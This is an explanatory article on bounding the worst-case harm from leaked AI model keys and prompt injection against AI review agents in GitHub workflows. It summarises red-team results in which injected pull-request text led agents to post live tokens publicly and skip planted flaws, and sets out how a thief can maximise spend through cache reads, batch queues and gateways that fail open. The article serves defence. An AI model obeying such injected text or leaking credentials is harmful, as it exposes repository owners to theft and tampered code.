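# Worst-case bounds for leaked API keys and prompt injection in AI developer tools

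## What does it mean to bound the worst case?

In computer security, a bound is an upper limit on the harm that can follow when a key leaks or a program misbehaves. It holds whatever the attacker or the program does, as long as its stated assumptions are true. This reasoning goes back to the shared computers of the 1970s. It now also applies to software development, where teams let AI agents (programs in which a language model decides what to do next) read text from strangers while holding keys whose use costs money and tokens that can change code.

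### The setting

A repository holds the files of a software project and their history. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers can discuss, merge into the code or refuse. Outsiders usually prepare their changes in a fork, their own copy of the repository. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a new pull request can start an automated job called a workflow, which runs on a machine called a runner. GitHub provides Linux, Windows and macOS virtual machines as runners, but repository owners can use their own machines instead.

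A review workflow starts an AI agent that reads a pull request and posts its opinion as a comment. The workflow needs two credentials. The model key is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it send paid requests to an AI model provider. The workflow token, which the platform issues, lets the workflow act on the repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. The token expires when the job finishes, or after six hours at most on GitHub-hosted runners. Owners can set its access to read, write or none separately for issues, pull requests, deployments and other parts of a project (GitHub, 2021).

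Such agents are common. In a September 2026 search of GitHub, reported in *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's ready-made agent step, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's. They also ran attacks against live workflows in repositories they owned. These experiments cover the fully automated case, in which an outsider's contribution starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. A file that refers to one of these steps may not use it that way, so the counts measure how widespread the tools are, not how many repositories are exposed.

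### A running example

Consider a public repository with a review agent. Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request, and each pull request starts the agent on a GitHub-hosted runner without a maintainer's approval. The agent uses a model key that is billed to the owner and serves no other purpose. The key has a spend cap of $50 a month, at which point the provider refuses further paid requests. Reviews have used $20 so far this month, leaving $30 of headroom. The workflow token can only read code and write comments.

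In a real GitHub repository, a workflow that starts in the ordinary way from a public fork's pull request gets a read-only token and none of the repository's secrets, so the agent could neither call its model nor post its review. The example therefore assumes that the owner has chosen the alternative trigger, which supplies the secrets and a token that can write. Isbarov and colleagues regard this trigger as the natural choice for anyone who wants automated review of outside contributions. The example also simplifies what the token allows. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes the platform's own system for running agents, adding a comment, creating an issue and adding a label all require the same write permission for issues, so an owner who works from real settings should write down that wider permission.

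The runner in the example uses GitHub's default setup, in which everything in a job shares one trust domain. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an engineering post about the same system, describes keys and tokens stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see. The agent can therefore read the model key as well as spend money with it.

### The method

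Working out a bound takes four steps, whether the component in question is an agent or a key in a thief's hands.

1. Assume that the component is fully hostile.
2. List its authority, meaning everything it is technically able to do, whether or not anyone meant it to.
3. Find the largest harm that this authority allows.
4. For each limit on that harm, name the mechanism outside the model that enforces it.

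Assuming that the component is hostile removes the need to work out in advance why it would misbehave, even though most reviews are harmless. The same analysis applies whether a thief holds the key, the model makes a mistake, or a pull request contains a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that an AI system follows as if it were an instruction. GitHub designs its agent system on the same assumption, against an adversary who can make untrusted parts "behave arbitrarily within the privileges granted to them".

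Lists of an agent's authority tend to be incomplete. In one workflow that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the standard step that copies the code onto the runner also saved the workflow token in a file there. The agent could read that file, and an injected instruction led one of the older models to post the live token in a public comment. A list based on the agent's intended job would omit the file. Simulated tests also missed real risks. AgentDojo, a benchmark that imitates an agent's tools, classed as safe 10 of the 14 attack channels that succeeded on real runners. It was the best of the three simulators compared, though none had been built to model such machines.

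Authority also includes the power to acquire more of it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper on computers with many users, considers whether someone named O'Hara has any way to reach file X. To answer that, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether he can change the rule about who has access, whether he can change who may change that rule, and so on. Agents usually acquire more authority through credentials, so every key within an agent's reach adds that key's authority to the list.

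In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, equates the impact of an injection with the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. The size of the harm therefore depends on what a competent attacker would do with those tools, regardless of the model's character or past behavior.

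A limit counts towards a worst-case bound only if it holds whatever the model does. An instruction telling the agent to post one comment per review doesn't qualify, because a hostile agent can ignore it. In GitHub's system, the agent has no write access and can only propose changes. After it exits, a separate process checks the proposals and applies those that pass. The workflow's author can set a ceiling in that process, such as three new pull requests per run, and the model can't exceed it. The same pipeline includes a second AI model that looks for leaked secrets and malicious code in the agent's output. This second model may well stop many attacks, but it cannot count towards a bound because it is also a model reading text that an attacker has influenced.

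Even a sound worst-case bound needs its conditions and time period stated. GitHub says that the isolation between components depends on the firewall, the container software, the operating system's kernel and the hardware, and that covert channels are out of scope. The bound also depends on the owner's configuration being correct. A limit of three pull requests per run doesn't cap the daily total if strangers can start unlimited runs.

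### Least privilege

The obvious way to lower a bound is to grant less authority. Saltzer and Schroeder made this one of their eight design principles, least privilege, under which every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. They illustrate unequal authority with an airline. A reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. Even if the airline doesn't suspect the reservation agent of anything, it may want to keep that list from him so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

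Their main argument for least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also argue that it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. In the example repository, the token cannot merge code because the reviewer only comments and doesn't need that permission. GitHub's default settings did not always follow this principle. When GitHub described its permission settings in 2021, the default was still read and write access to everything.

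Restricting an agent can block legitimate work. When Isbarov and colleagues restricted the agent's tools, one of five legitimate review tasks failed because it needed the command line. Some risk also usually has to remain, because an agent that can do no harm is usually useless. GitHub points out that an agent with no secrets could still flood maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, using the same access that makes it useful.

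### The confused deputy

A program can also do damage with privileges that it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

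Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who invoked it. The compiler had no way to specify which authority a particular write should use. Least privilege would have helped only in part. Limiting the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could then have named the statistics file instead. Hardy warns anyone looking for a simpler repair to remember this.

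His own remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file along with the request, and the compiler uses only that capability to write its debugging output. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

A review agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because it uses its owner's credentials while working on text supplied by a stranger. But the agent is harder to protect. Hardy's compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks that prompt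 injection may never be fully mitigated. He recommends designing around the weakness with safeguards that do not depend on a language model.

He also passes on a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive and would settle many design questions, but not all of them in the example repository. Strangers have no right to spend the owner's money, yet every review of a stranger's pull request costs the owner money. The repository therefore also needs a limit on how much can be spent.

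### Bounds and probabilities

Another way to assess an agent is to attack it repeatedly and count the successes. Isbarov and colleagues ran each of their scenarios five times, and many attacks failed every time. This is weaker evidence than it looks. By the standard method they use, the Wilson interval, zero successes in *n* runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

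For five runs, this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. Lowering the figure to 1% would take about 380 runs without a success, and the result would apply only to that attack on that model and workflow.

An attacker can also try repeatedly, since opening a pull request is free. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 pull requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, but this offers little reassurance because an attacker can change the wording after each failure.

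Attack success rates are still useful for choosing between models. In the same study and workflow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed both of the attacks that arrived in a project instruction file, while Claude Opus 4.7 followed neither, which is a good reason to prefer Opus 4.7. The worst-case bound is the same for both models because both would have access to the same key and token.

The worst-case bound is the right basis for deciding whether to make an agent available to strangers and how much authority to give it. Rates help with choices that don't change its authority, such as which model to use or where to focus monitoring. But a bound can be too high to be useful. If an agent's token can rewrite the whole project, the bound is the whole project, and until someone reduces that authority, developers can only try to make harm less likely. David C goes further, concluding that a language model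 may not belong in a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Three accounts of harm

The harm that a key or an agent can do should be counted separately under three headings: money, secrets and data, and changes to code or other systems. The last two match categories in an older classification by Saltzer and Schroeder, who divided security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. They had no separate category for money, but denial of use is the closest, because an attacker who exhausts the month's budget also stops the reviews it pays for.

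A limit on one kind of loss does not limit the others. The $50 cap does not prevent leaks, since a single cheap request is enough to put a secret in a public comment. The token's lack of permission to change code has no effect on the bill. Hiding the model key from the agent helps protect the key but does not limit spending. GitHub's system can keep the key in a separate component that forwards the agent's requests to the model provider, but GitHub cautions against relying on that component to check who is calling it from inside the agent's container. Hostile code in the container may therefore be able to spend money using the key even if it cannot steal it.

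Isbarov and colleagues tested one countermeasure at a time against nine attacks that had worked through pull requests, and their results show the same separation in practice.

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still succeeded | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Do not save the workflow token on the runner | 6 of 9 | Theft of a model key, wasted spending, four manipulated reviews |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | Wasted spending, four manipulated reviews |
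| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | All nine, though the agent could no longer merge code by itself |

The wasted spending is called denial of wallet, in which an attacker makes someone else's system run paid requests until money or quota runs out, without stealing the key. In the manipulated reviews, the agent failed to report a flaw that the attacker had planted. These reviews are grouped with changes to code because the damage comes when somebody trusts the review and merges the flaw. The nine attacks are a small, hand-picked set, so the fractions are weak evidence of how often attacks succeed elsewhere. They do show that a defence against one kind of harm cannot replace defences against the others.

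Although the limits are separate, a loss in the secrets account can lead to losses in the other two. Whoever steals a credential gains its authority, so the four steps must be repeated for that credential with the thief holding it. In the example repository, the workflow token expires when its job ends, within six hours, but a thief can use the model key until the provider stops accepting it.

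## How much can a thief spend with a capped key?

Someone who steals the model key from the example repository can send requests directly to the provider, as fast as the provider will accept them. The $50 spend cap limits the owner's loss, but providers take time to detect that spending has reached a cap, and a fast thief can spend more than another $50 in that time.

### The loss in one billing period

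Suppose that the key leaks and that nobody revokes it or changes the cap before the month ends. The thief first uses up the headroom, *H*, which is the unspent part of the cap. The provider then goes on serving requests for a while, because its record of spending lags behind the requests themselves. If this enforcement delay lasts at most *d* minutes and the thief's burn rate is at most *r* dollars a minute, the second stage costs at most *r* × *d*. Finally the provider starts to refuse new requests, but those already running may continue to the end, at a remaining cost of at most *C*. The loss in one billing period is therefore at most

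*H* + *r* × *d* + *C*.

The last two terms together are the overshoot, the spending above the cap.

Imagine that the example repository's provider takes up to 10 minutes to enforce a cap, lets one customer spend no more than $16 a minute, and never has more than $5 of accepted work left to finish. With $30 of headroom, the bound is

$30 + ($16 × 10) + $5 = $195.

The owner's bill for the month comes to $215 on a $50 cap, including the $20 that legitimate reviews had already cost. The overshoot is $165, more than three times the cap. At full speed, the thief uses up the $30 left under the cap in less than two minutes, and nearly all the damage happens during the delay.

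The size of the cap does not affect the overshoot. If the owner had set the cap at $25, the headroom would be $5 and the bound would fall only from $195 to $170. On the first of the month the headroom is the whole cap, so the same theft could cost $215. Owners cannot know when a key will leak, so they should plan for that larger figure. If the stolen key still works the next month, the cap resets and the thief can spend more.

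The formula assumes that the provider counts everything the key can buy, that the thief cannot raise the cap, and that *r*, *d* and *C* are true maximums. A key that can only send model requests normally cannot raise the cap, because providers keep billing settings behind separate permissions. The other two conditions are harder to meet.

### Checking the price in advance

A provider cannot know the price of a request before running it. AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually somewhat shorter than a word, and they charge more for output than for input. The provider can count the input tokens when the request arrives, but it doesn't know how long the answer will be until the model finishes writing it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5, a model for long coding tasks, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request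 with 10,000 input tokens costs 5 cents if the answer is 500 tokens long and $1.04 if it is 50,000.

If the provider checks the balance first and adds up the cost afterwards, some requests will take the account over its cap. Parallel requests make this worse, since hundreds can pass the check before any has added to the total.

Providers could close this gap by reserving the highest possible price of each request and releasing the unused part afterwards, but they would then refuse some requests that would have fit under the cap. With $30 left under the cap and $1.04 reserved per request, the provider would have to refuse the 29th simultaneous request, even if the 28 already running ended up costing 5 cents each. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* both describe a looser method, in which the cap acts on costs that the provider has already tracked or estimated.

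### The burn rate

The $16 a minute in the example comes from real prices and limits. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three sets of limits for customers at different levels. Under the lowest set, a customer can send Opus 5.5 up to 2 million input tokens a minute and receive up to 400,000 output tokens. The input costs $8 and the output another $8. The two higher sets allow $40 and $80 a minute. Anthropic moves customers up automatically as they build a history of use, so the amount a thief can spend per minute can rise without the owner choosing to raise it.

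The $16 figure is a true maximum for the hypothetical provider but only a rough guide for Anthropic's own service, because it covers one model at standard prices and each model has its own limits. A thief who ran Opus 5.5 alongside Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could spend up to $34 a minute under the same set of limits. Some options also cost more, such as a faster mode of Opus 5.5 that has separate limits and costs twice as much per token.

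Caching opens a larger gap, because Anthropic bills for tokens read from the cache but does not count them towards the limit on input tokens. Customers who often send the same long text can have Anthropic store it, and later requests read the stored copy at a reduced price, 20 cents per million tokens for Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute processes 10 million, because 8 million come from the cache. On Opus 5.5 those 8 million would add $1.60 a minute.

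The token limits don't keep the figure at 8 million. The limit on the number of requests does cap it, but at a much higher level. The lowest set of limits allows 4,000 requests a minute to Opus 5.5, and each request can contain up to a million tokens. If nearly all of those tokens came from the cache, the reads alone would cost close to $800 a minute. Anthropic does not guarantee that customers can reach their limits, so the practical figure is probably far lower, but a worst-case bound can't assume that the service will be too busy to handle a thief's requests.

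Anthropic also limits how quickly a customer's use can grow from one minute to the next, which should slow down anyone who steals a rarely used key. The effect is hard to quantify because the permitted growth varies by model and can change, and cache reads don't count towards it.

Customers' reports suggest that high burn rates occur in practice. In *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*, a developer on Google's forum described about $6,000 of charges within 40 minutes in April 2026, or $150 a minute, on a project that had been idle for months. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, another customer counted over a billion requests by a stranger in about a month. Google's rate limits blocked 99% of them, and the remaining 1% cost $6,909. Neither account includes independent confirmation, but the second illustrates how a thief who can keep trying can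 run up a large bill even when most requests are blocked.

Owners can reduce how fast a thief can spend. Anthropic lets customers divide an account into workspaces and set lower limits for each. Suppose the owner of the example repository allows 100,000 input tokens, 20,000 output tokens and 10 requests a minute. At standard Opus 5.5 prices, ordinary input and output then cost at most 80 cents a minute and cache reads at most $2. Over a 10-minute delay, this comes to $28 instead of $160, and the bound falls from $195 to $63. The owner needs all three limits because only the request limit restricts cache reads. For a small project, tightening these limits reduces the bound far more than lowering the cap by a few dollars.

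### Requests that are already running

The last term in the formula, *C*, is small if a customer only sends short requests and waits for the answers, but it can become large when the provider accepts work in bulk. Anthropic processes batches of requests in the background at half price, and its lowest limits allow 200,000 of these requests to wait in the queue. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output costs 3 cents on Opus 5.5, so a full queue of them costs $6,000.

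A thief could fill a queue with batch requests within minutes, while the recorded spending is still low. The bound then depends on whether the provider cancels waiting requests when the account reaches its cap or processes the whole queue. Google's *Billing* guide for its Gemini models warns that batch jobs and agent sessions can run past a project's cap. An owner who never uses batches should check whether the provider can disable them for a particular key.

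### What the providers offer

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let customers set a monthly spending cap. Each cap below covers a project, a workspace or a whole organisation, and all the keys inside share it. Anthropic's *Workspaces* says that every key belongs to exactly one workspace. To cap the review agent's key separately, the owner has to put it in a project or workspace with no other keys.

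| Control | What it covers | What the provider publishes about overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hard spend limit | One project or the whole organisation | Spending can "slightly exceed" the limit; no figure |
| Google, project cap for Gemini | One project's Gemini spending | Delay of up to around 10 minutes; batches and agent sessions can add more |
| Google Cloud, spend cap budget | One service in one project | Some delay; running requests finish and the customer pays for them |
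| Anthropic, customer-set spend limit | One workspace or the whole organisation | No figure |

Only one row contains a number that could go into the formula, and Google qualifies it with "around". OpenAI's "slightly" gives no definite limit for a thief spending at the maximum rate, though it may be accurate for ordinary customers. For most of these caps, an owner can therefore calculate a bound only by assuming a delay and leaving a margin.

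OpenAI offers hard limits, which stop requests, and spend alerts, which only send a notification. The difference is easy to miss in the settings, because a monthly spend limit for an organisation stops requests only if the customer also turns on a separate option to enforce it. An alert helps only if the provider sends it promptly and someone reads it in time. TechRadar's *$15k bill destroyed a solo developer's startup* describes a developer who revoked a key within minutes of an alert, but a lag in Google's billing had already let the charges reach $15,400.

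Google has two kinds of cap. *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced the first, for individual Gemini projects, on 16 March 2026. This cap takes effect after a delay of about 10 minutes, and users must pay for any overspending during the delay. The second is part of Google Cloud's general billing system and also covers some services unrelated to language models. To act faster, it usually relies on estimated costs at list prices, ignoring discounts and credits, so a customer with a large discount may hit the cap while the real bill is still below it. Google Cloud advises setting the budget slightly below the amount one can afford. In the example, that margin would be $165.

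Google also caps each billing account's monthly spending, starting at $250 for new paying customers and rising to $2,000 and then to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more. Anthropic's caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, with none for customers on custom terms. These caps protect the provider against unpaid bills and abuse as much as they protect the customer. A project that spends $50 a month gains little from a $500 cap and nothing useful from a $200,000 one, so its owner still needs a lower cap.

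A spend limit on Anthropic's default workspace, which every organisation has, may fail to count or stop certain kinds of use, including work in Anthropic's web console and sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. According to an older-looking instruction from Anthropic, customers cannot set a limit on that workspace. The organisation's limit covers all this use, but creating a separate workspace for the review key is still safer because the default workspace's exceptions do not apply there.

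### Gateways

Some companies send all requests through a gateway, a program that holds the provider's key and forwards requests from employees or agents. A gateway can enforce limits that the provider doesn't offer, such as a daily cap for each person. These limits apply to a thief who steals someone's access to the gateway, but a thief who steals the provider's key from the gateway can bypass them by sending requests directly to the provider, so the provider's own cap is still necessary.

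According to Anthropic's published account, its Claude apps gateway looks up a developer's spending in a database when a request arrives and refuses the request if the developer is over a cap. After the response, a meter counts the tokens and adds an estimated cost to the total. The meter also charges for requests that the developer cancels early and applies a default price to any model it does not recognise. Because the gateway checks spending before each request but adds the cost only after the response, a developer with one cent left can start 200 requests at the same moment and all 200 can pass.

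If the database doesn't respond within two seconds, the gateway forwards the request anyway. This is called failing open, and it is the default because it keeps a database fault from stopping everyone's work. The administrator can instead make the gateway fail closed, so that it refuses requests until the database recovers.

Failing open seriously weakens a worst-case bound, because *d* has no upper limit at the gateway while the database is down. A thief who can send enough requests might be able to slow the database down on purpose. Failing open is still reasonable for ordinary faults, since most developers are honest and the database will probably be back soon, but an administrator who needs a worst-case bound must either fail closed or calculate the bound from the provider's cap alone.

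A cap set for a group or organisation in Anthropic's gateway applies to each member separately, not to their combined spending. With a default cap of $500 a month, an organisation of 40 developers can therefore spend $20,000 a month.

### How OpenAI's limits changed

The project limits that OpenAI introduced in May 2024 have kept their name, but their effect has changed. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, a blog post about the feature, quoted the settings page's statement that requests above the monthly amount "will be rejected". He welcomed the limits because they finally let people put an experimental demo online without risking bankruptcy if it became popular.

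OpenAI later changed the organisation-wide budget from a cut-off to an alert without announcing it, as a customer reported in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Project limits also stopped blocking requests. One customer, whose team relied on them for dozens of projects, set a test project's limit to $1 and spent more than that. The customer received a warning email, but the requests kept working. The customer wrote in *Project limits not being respected* that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the change and admitted that the documentation was wrong.

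By mid-October 2025, ea016 had pointed out in *OpenAI removed budget limits from their API*, a post on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, that customers on the highest tier could no longer cap a leaked key's spending below OpenAI's own limit of $200,000 a month. OpenAI restored hard limits for projects and organisations on 22 July 2026, according to its *Changelog*. A developer who had read the settings page in 2024 and never checked again would have relied for at least nine months on a cap that did not exist.

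Most of this history comes from customers' posts, and OpenAI may have had good technical reasons for the change. One forum member suspected that delays in counting usage had made the old limits unreliable. Either way, the $1 test is worth copying. The owner creates a separate project with a very low cap, deliberately spends past it and checks that the provider refuses further requests.

The test should check the error code, because the same general error can have several causes. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists different codes for a project's limit, an organisation's limit, OpenAI's own limit and an empty prepaid balance. A request that fails because of a rate limit does not show whether the cap works.

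The same test gives an estimate of the delay. If the requests cost 20 cents a minute and the provider stops them at $3 on a $1 cap, the $2 overshoot implies a delay of about 10 minutes. The delay matters more than the amount, because at the thief's rate of $16 a minute the same delay would cost $160. A single test cannot establish the longest possible delay, so it makes sense to repeat the test occasionally and assume a delay longer than the longest one measured.

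### Prepaid credit

Prepaid credit also acts as a cap, with the account balance as its headroom, and the rest of the formula stays the same. OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing* warns customers not to treat the balance as "an instantaneous spending cutoff". Both OpenAI and Google let the balance fall below zero when requests get through during the delay, and deduct the deficit from the next purchase.

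This only works if automatic top-up is off. When it is on, the provider charges the customer's card for more credit whenever the balance runs low, so the headroom also includes every purchase the provider can make. OpenAI turns on automatic top-up during setup unless the customer declines it. Google recommends it to avoid interruptions, which is sensible for a business that worries more about outages than theft. Both companies let customers limit the month's automatic purchases. With a balance of $30 and $100 remaining under that limit, the headroom is $130.

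Unlike a monthly cap, prepaid credit without top-up does not reset on the first of the month, so a thief with a working key gains nothing by waiting. Under OpenAI's terms, used credits may also qualify for a refund if OpenAI confirms that the use was unauthorised.

The main disadvantage of a prepaid balance is that it usually serves the whole account. When a Google prepaid balance reaches zero, every Gemini key in every project on that billing account stops working. A key that leaks from a forgotten prototype can therefore shut down a company's main product. Separate caps for each project contain the damage better. The two controls work well together, because a limited balance still limits the loss if a project's cap fails.

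### An $82,314 bill

A theft in February 2026 shows what can happen when no cap limits spending. According to Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, a software business that normally spent about $180 a month on Gemini incurred $82,314.44 in charges in 48 hours, mostly from requests for images and text from Gemini 3 Pro. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, adds that the business was a team of three developers in Mexico, who said Google had not offered to reduce the bill.

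Both articles rely on a Reddit post by one of the developers, so the details are not independently confirmed. The developers said they had made no obvious mistake. After discovering the theft, they deleted the exposed keys and turned off access to Gemini. One of them argued that Google should automatically stop or query charges when spending jumps so far above normal.

The thief's spending averaged about $29 a minute, well below what some accounts allow. The loss was large mainly because the theft lasted so long. At the same average rate, a $250 cap with a 10-minute delay would have limited the loss to roughly $540, plus the cost of requests still running. Thieves do not spend at a constant rate, and a burst at $150 a minute during the delay would have raised the figure to $1,750, still only about 2% of the actual bill. Google introduced project caps for Gemini about a month after the theft.

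Even with an imprecise cap, the loss from a leaked key stops growing within minutes instead of continuing for as long as the key works. Small projects should still account for overshoot, which can be large relative to a $50 cap.

### Denial of wallet

In a denial-of-wallet attack, the attacker spends the owner's money through the review agent instead of stealing the key. In Anthropic's pricing example, the tokens for a coding session on Opus 5.5 cost 50 cents, with 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. If each review costs the same, 60 pull requests use up the $30 of headroom. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model, since normal reviews of worthless code cost just as much.

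A spend cap limits this attack too, and the overshoot is usually smaller because the attacker's requests must go through the workflow. If the workflow runs at most *n* reviews a day and each costs at most *m* dollars, the daily loss is at most *n* × *m*. With 10 reviews a day at 50 cents each, the attacker needs six days to use up the $30, and a maintainer will probably have noticed by then.

Something outside the model has to enforce both limits, as with any limit in a worst-case bound. The workflow can count its own runs, and a gateway or similar component between the agent and the provider can stop a review when it reaches its 50-cent limit.

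These lower figures also require that the agent cannot read the model key. In the example it can, so the bound stays at $195 until the owner moves the key somewhere the agent cannot read it.

Limiting the total number of reviews per day is more reliable than limiting each GitHub account to a few, because one person may control many accounts. But an attacker can then use up all 10 of the day's reviews, leaving none for anyone else.

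### When the cap works

A cap protects the owner's money by refusing requests, including legitimate ones, because the provider can't tell them from the thief's. OpenAI warns that hard limits can interrupt live services. Once an Anthropic customer reaches the cap for its tier, Anthropic refuses all further requests until the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. In the example, a thief who uses the key on the third of the month can exhaust the allowance in minutes and leave the project without automated reviews for four weeks.

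For many projects this is only an inconvenience, since people can review pull requests themselves. It is more serious if the project treats a missing review as a pass, because an attacker could empty the budget and then submit a harmful change when no agent is available to examine it. Requiring a review before any merge prevents this, but then an attacker with 60 worthless pull requests can stop all work on the project until a maintainer steps in. This is the same tradeoff as with the gateway's database, where failing closed is safer than failing open but makes disruption easier.

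A shorter cap period reduces the disruption. If the owner replaced the $50 monthly cap with a $2 daily cap, an attacker could stop reviews only until midnight, but could do so again the next day. A daily cap can also block ordinary use, since reviews might cost $5 on a busy day even in a month that costs only $30. The caps that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer directly are monthly, so a daily cap requires a gateway such as Anthropic's or the owner's own program.

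The owner's response can also remove the bound. Raising the cap restores the reviews, but it also lets the thief spend more if the stolen key still works. On Google Cloud, if a customer manually lifts a cap after Google has enforced it, the cap does not act again for the rest of the month unless the customer also raises its amount. An owner rushing to restore service could therefore leave the thief active with no cap. The owner should revoke the stolen key before restoring service.

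## What do rotating and revoking a key add?

A spend cap limits what a thief can take in one month, but it resets on the first of the next month. The total loss therefore also depends on the exposure window, the time from a key's leak until the provider stops accepting it. Owners can shorten that window by revoking the key, which disables it, or by rotating it, which replaces it with a new key and disables the old one.

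### Losses over several months

In the example repository, a thief can spend at most $195 in the month of the leak and $215 in each later month, when the whole cap may still be unused. In general, if the cap is *K*, the headroom at the time of the leak is *H*, the overshoot is at most *S* a month, and the key works in *n* calendar months, the loss is at most

*H* + *S* + (*n* − 1) × (*K* + *S*).

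For the example, this is $195 + (*n* − 1) × $215, or $410 over two calendar months and $10,300 over 48. No monthly bill exceeds $215, so an owner who rarely checks the account could overlook the theft for a long time.

The formula counts calendar months because the cap resets each calendar month. A key created on 31 January and disabled 30 days later still works in early March, so it touches three calendar months and the bound is $625. A 28-day period touches at most two, so an owner who replaces the key every 27 days, leaving a day for delays, keeps the bound for each leaked key at $410.

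For very short windows, the burn rate sets a lower limit than the cap does. At $16 a minute, and with up to $5 of accepted work still to finish, a thief can spend at most $85 in five minutes. After just under 12 minutes, this limit reaches $195, the most that the cap and its delay allow. Revoking the key after that point doesn't lower the bound for the first month, because the thief may already have spent the full amount.

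| Exposure window | Calendar months it can touch | Most the thief can spend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | $85 |
| 1 hour | 2 | $410 |
| 28 days | 2 | $410 |
| 30 days | 3 | $625 |
| 48 calendar months | 48 | $10,300 |

All these figures assume $30 of headroom at the start. The one-hour figure applies only if the hour includes midnight at the end of a month; otherwise it is $195.

The formula also assumes that the key cannot create other credentials. In Datadog Security Labs' *Tales from the cloud trenches*, intruders used a leaked Amazon Web Services key to create new users. Disabling the original key does not remove such users. A key that can only send model requests cannot create users this way.

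### Rotation, revocation and expiry

Scheduled rotation replaces a key on fixed dates, so it limits the exposure window even for thefts that nobody notices. Revoking a key after detecting a leak can end the exposure much sooner, but it gives no bound by itself, because a leak may go undetected for years.

Some credentials expire after minutes or hours, as the workflow token does. Their main advantage over a rotation schedule is that nobody has to remember to disable them. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), the share of AWS users with access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Datadog sells monitoring software, and some of those owners may never have planned to rotate their keys. Still, a written policy of replacing keys every quarter cannot count towards a bound unless a program enforces it.

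*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026), a study of keys exposed on websites, recommends that providers promote short-lived credentials and automated rotation. In *Check for long-term API keys*, the security company Trend Micro similarly advises customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, to delete their long-term keys.

A short lifetime does little to reduce the first month's bill, because even a one-hour credential gives a thief plenty of time to spend $195. It helps later, because an old copy of the credential found in a log or a backup no longer works.

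Short-lived credentials also need an issuer, and whoever controls it can keep getting new ones. In the example, an attacker who steals one job's workflow token can open another pull request and try to steal the next job's token. The bound for a short-lived credential therefore has to include the authority to request more.

### Replacing a key safely

The owner of the example repository could make a scheduled replacement in five steps.

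1. Create the new key in the same workspace as the old one. Both keys then share the $50 cap, so having two of them doesn't raise the monthly bound.
2. Store the new key where the workflow reads it, and run a test review.
3. Check the provider's usage records until the old key shows no legitimate use. Otherwise, a forgotten program that still depends on it will fail at the next step.
4. Disable the old key.
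5. Send small requests with the old key until the provider has refused all of them for several minutes.

During rotation, the old and new keys both work from the first step until the provider refuses the old one. This overlap avoids an interruption, but it counts towards the old key's exposure window. With a 27-day schedule and a three-day overlap, each key works for 30 days, which can fall across three calendar months.

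After a known leak, the owner should disable the old key before creating its replacement. This stops reviews for a few minutes, but leaving the old key active until the new one is ready would give the thief more time. If the thief has already used up the workspace's cap, a new key there would not work until the next month, so the owner can create the key in a new workspace with its own cap.

This is easy in the example because the key serves only the review agent. When several programs share a key, disabling it breaks all of them. Demir and colleagues suggest this as one reason many owners in their study didn't revoke exposed keys.

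### Why deleting the file is not enough

A provider accepts a key from anyone who sends it. Deleting the file that contained the key removes one copy, but the key still works.

The deleted text usually remains in the repository, because Git, the system that records changes to a project, keeps earlier versions. *How Bad Can It Git?*, a 2019 study of secrets on GitHub by Meli, McNiece and Reaves, checked developers who had removed a secret and found that none had also rewritten the project's history to erase it.

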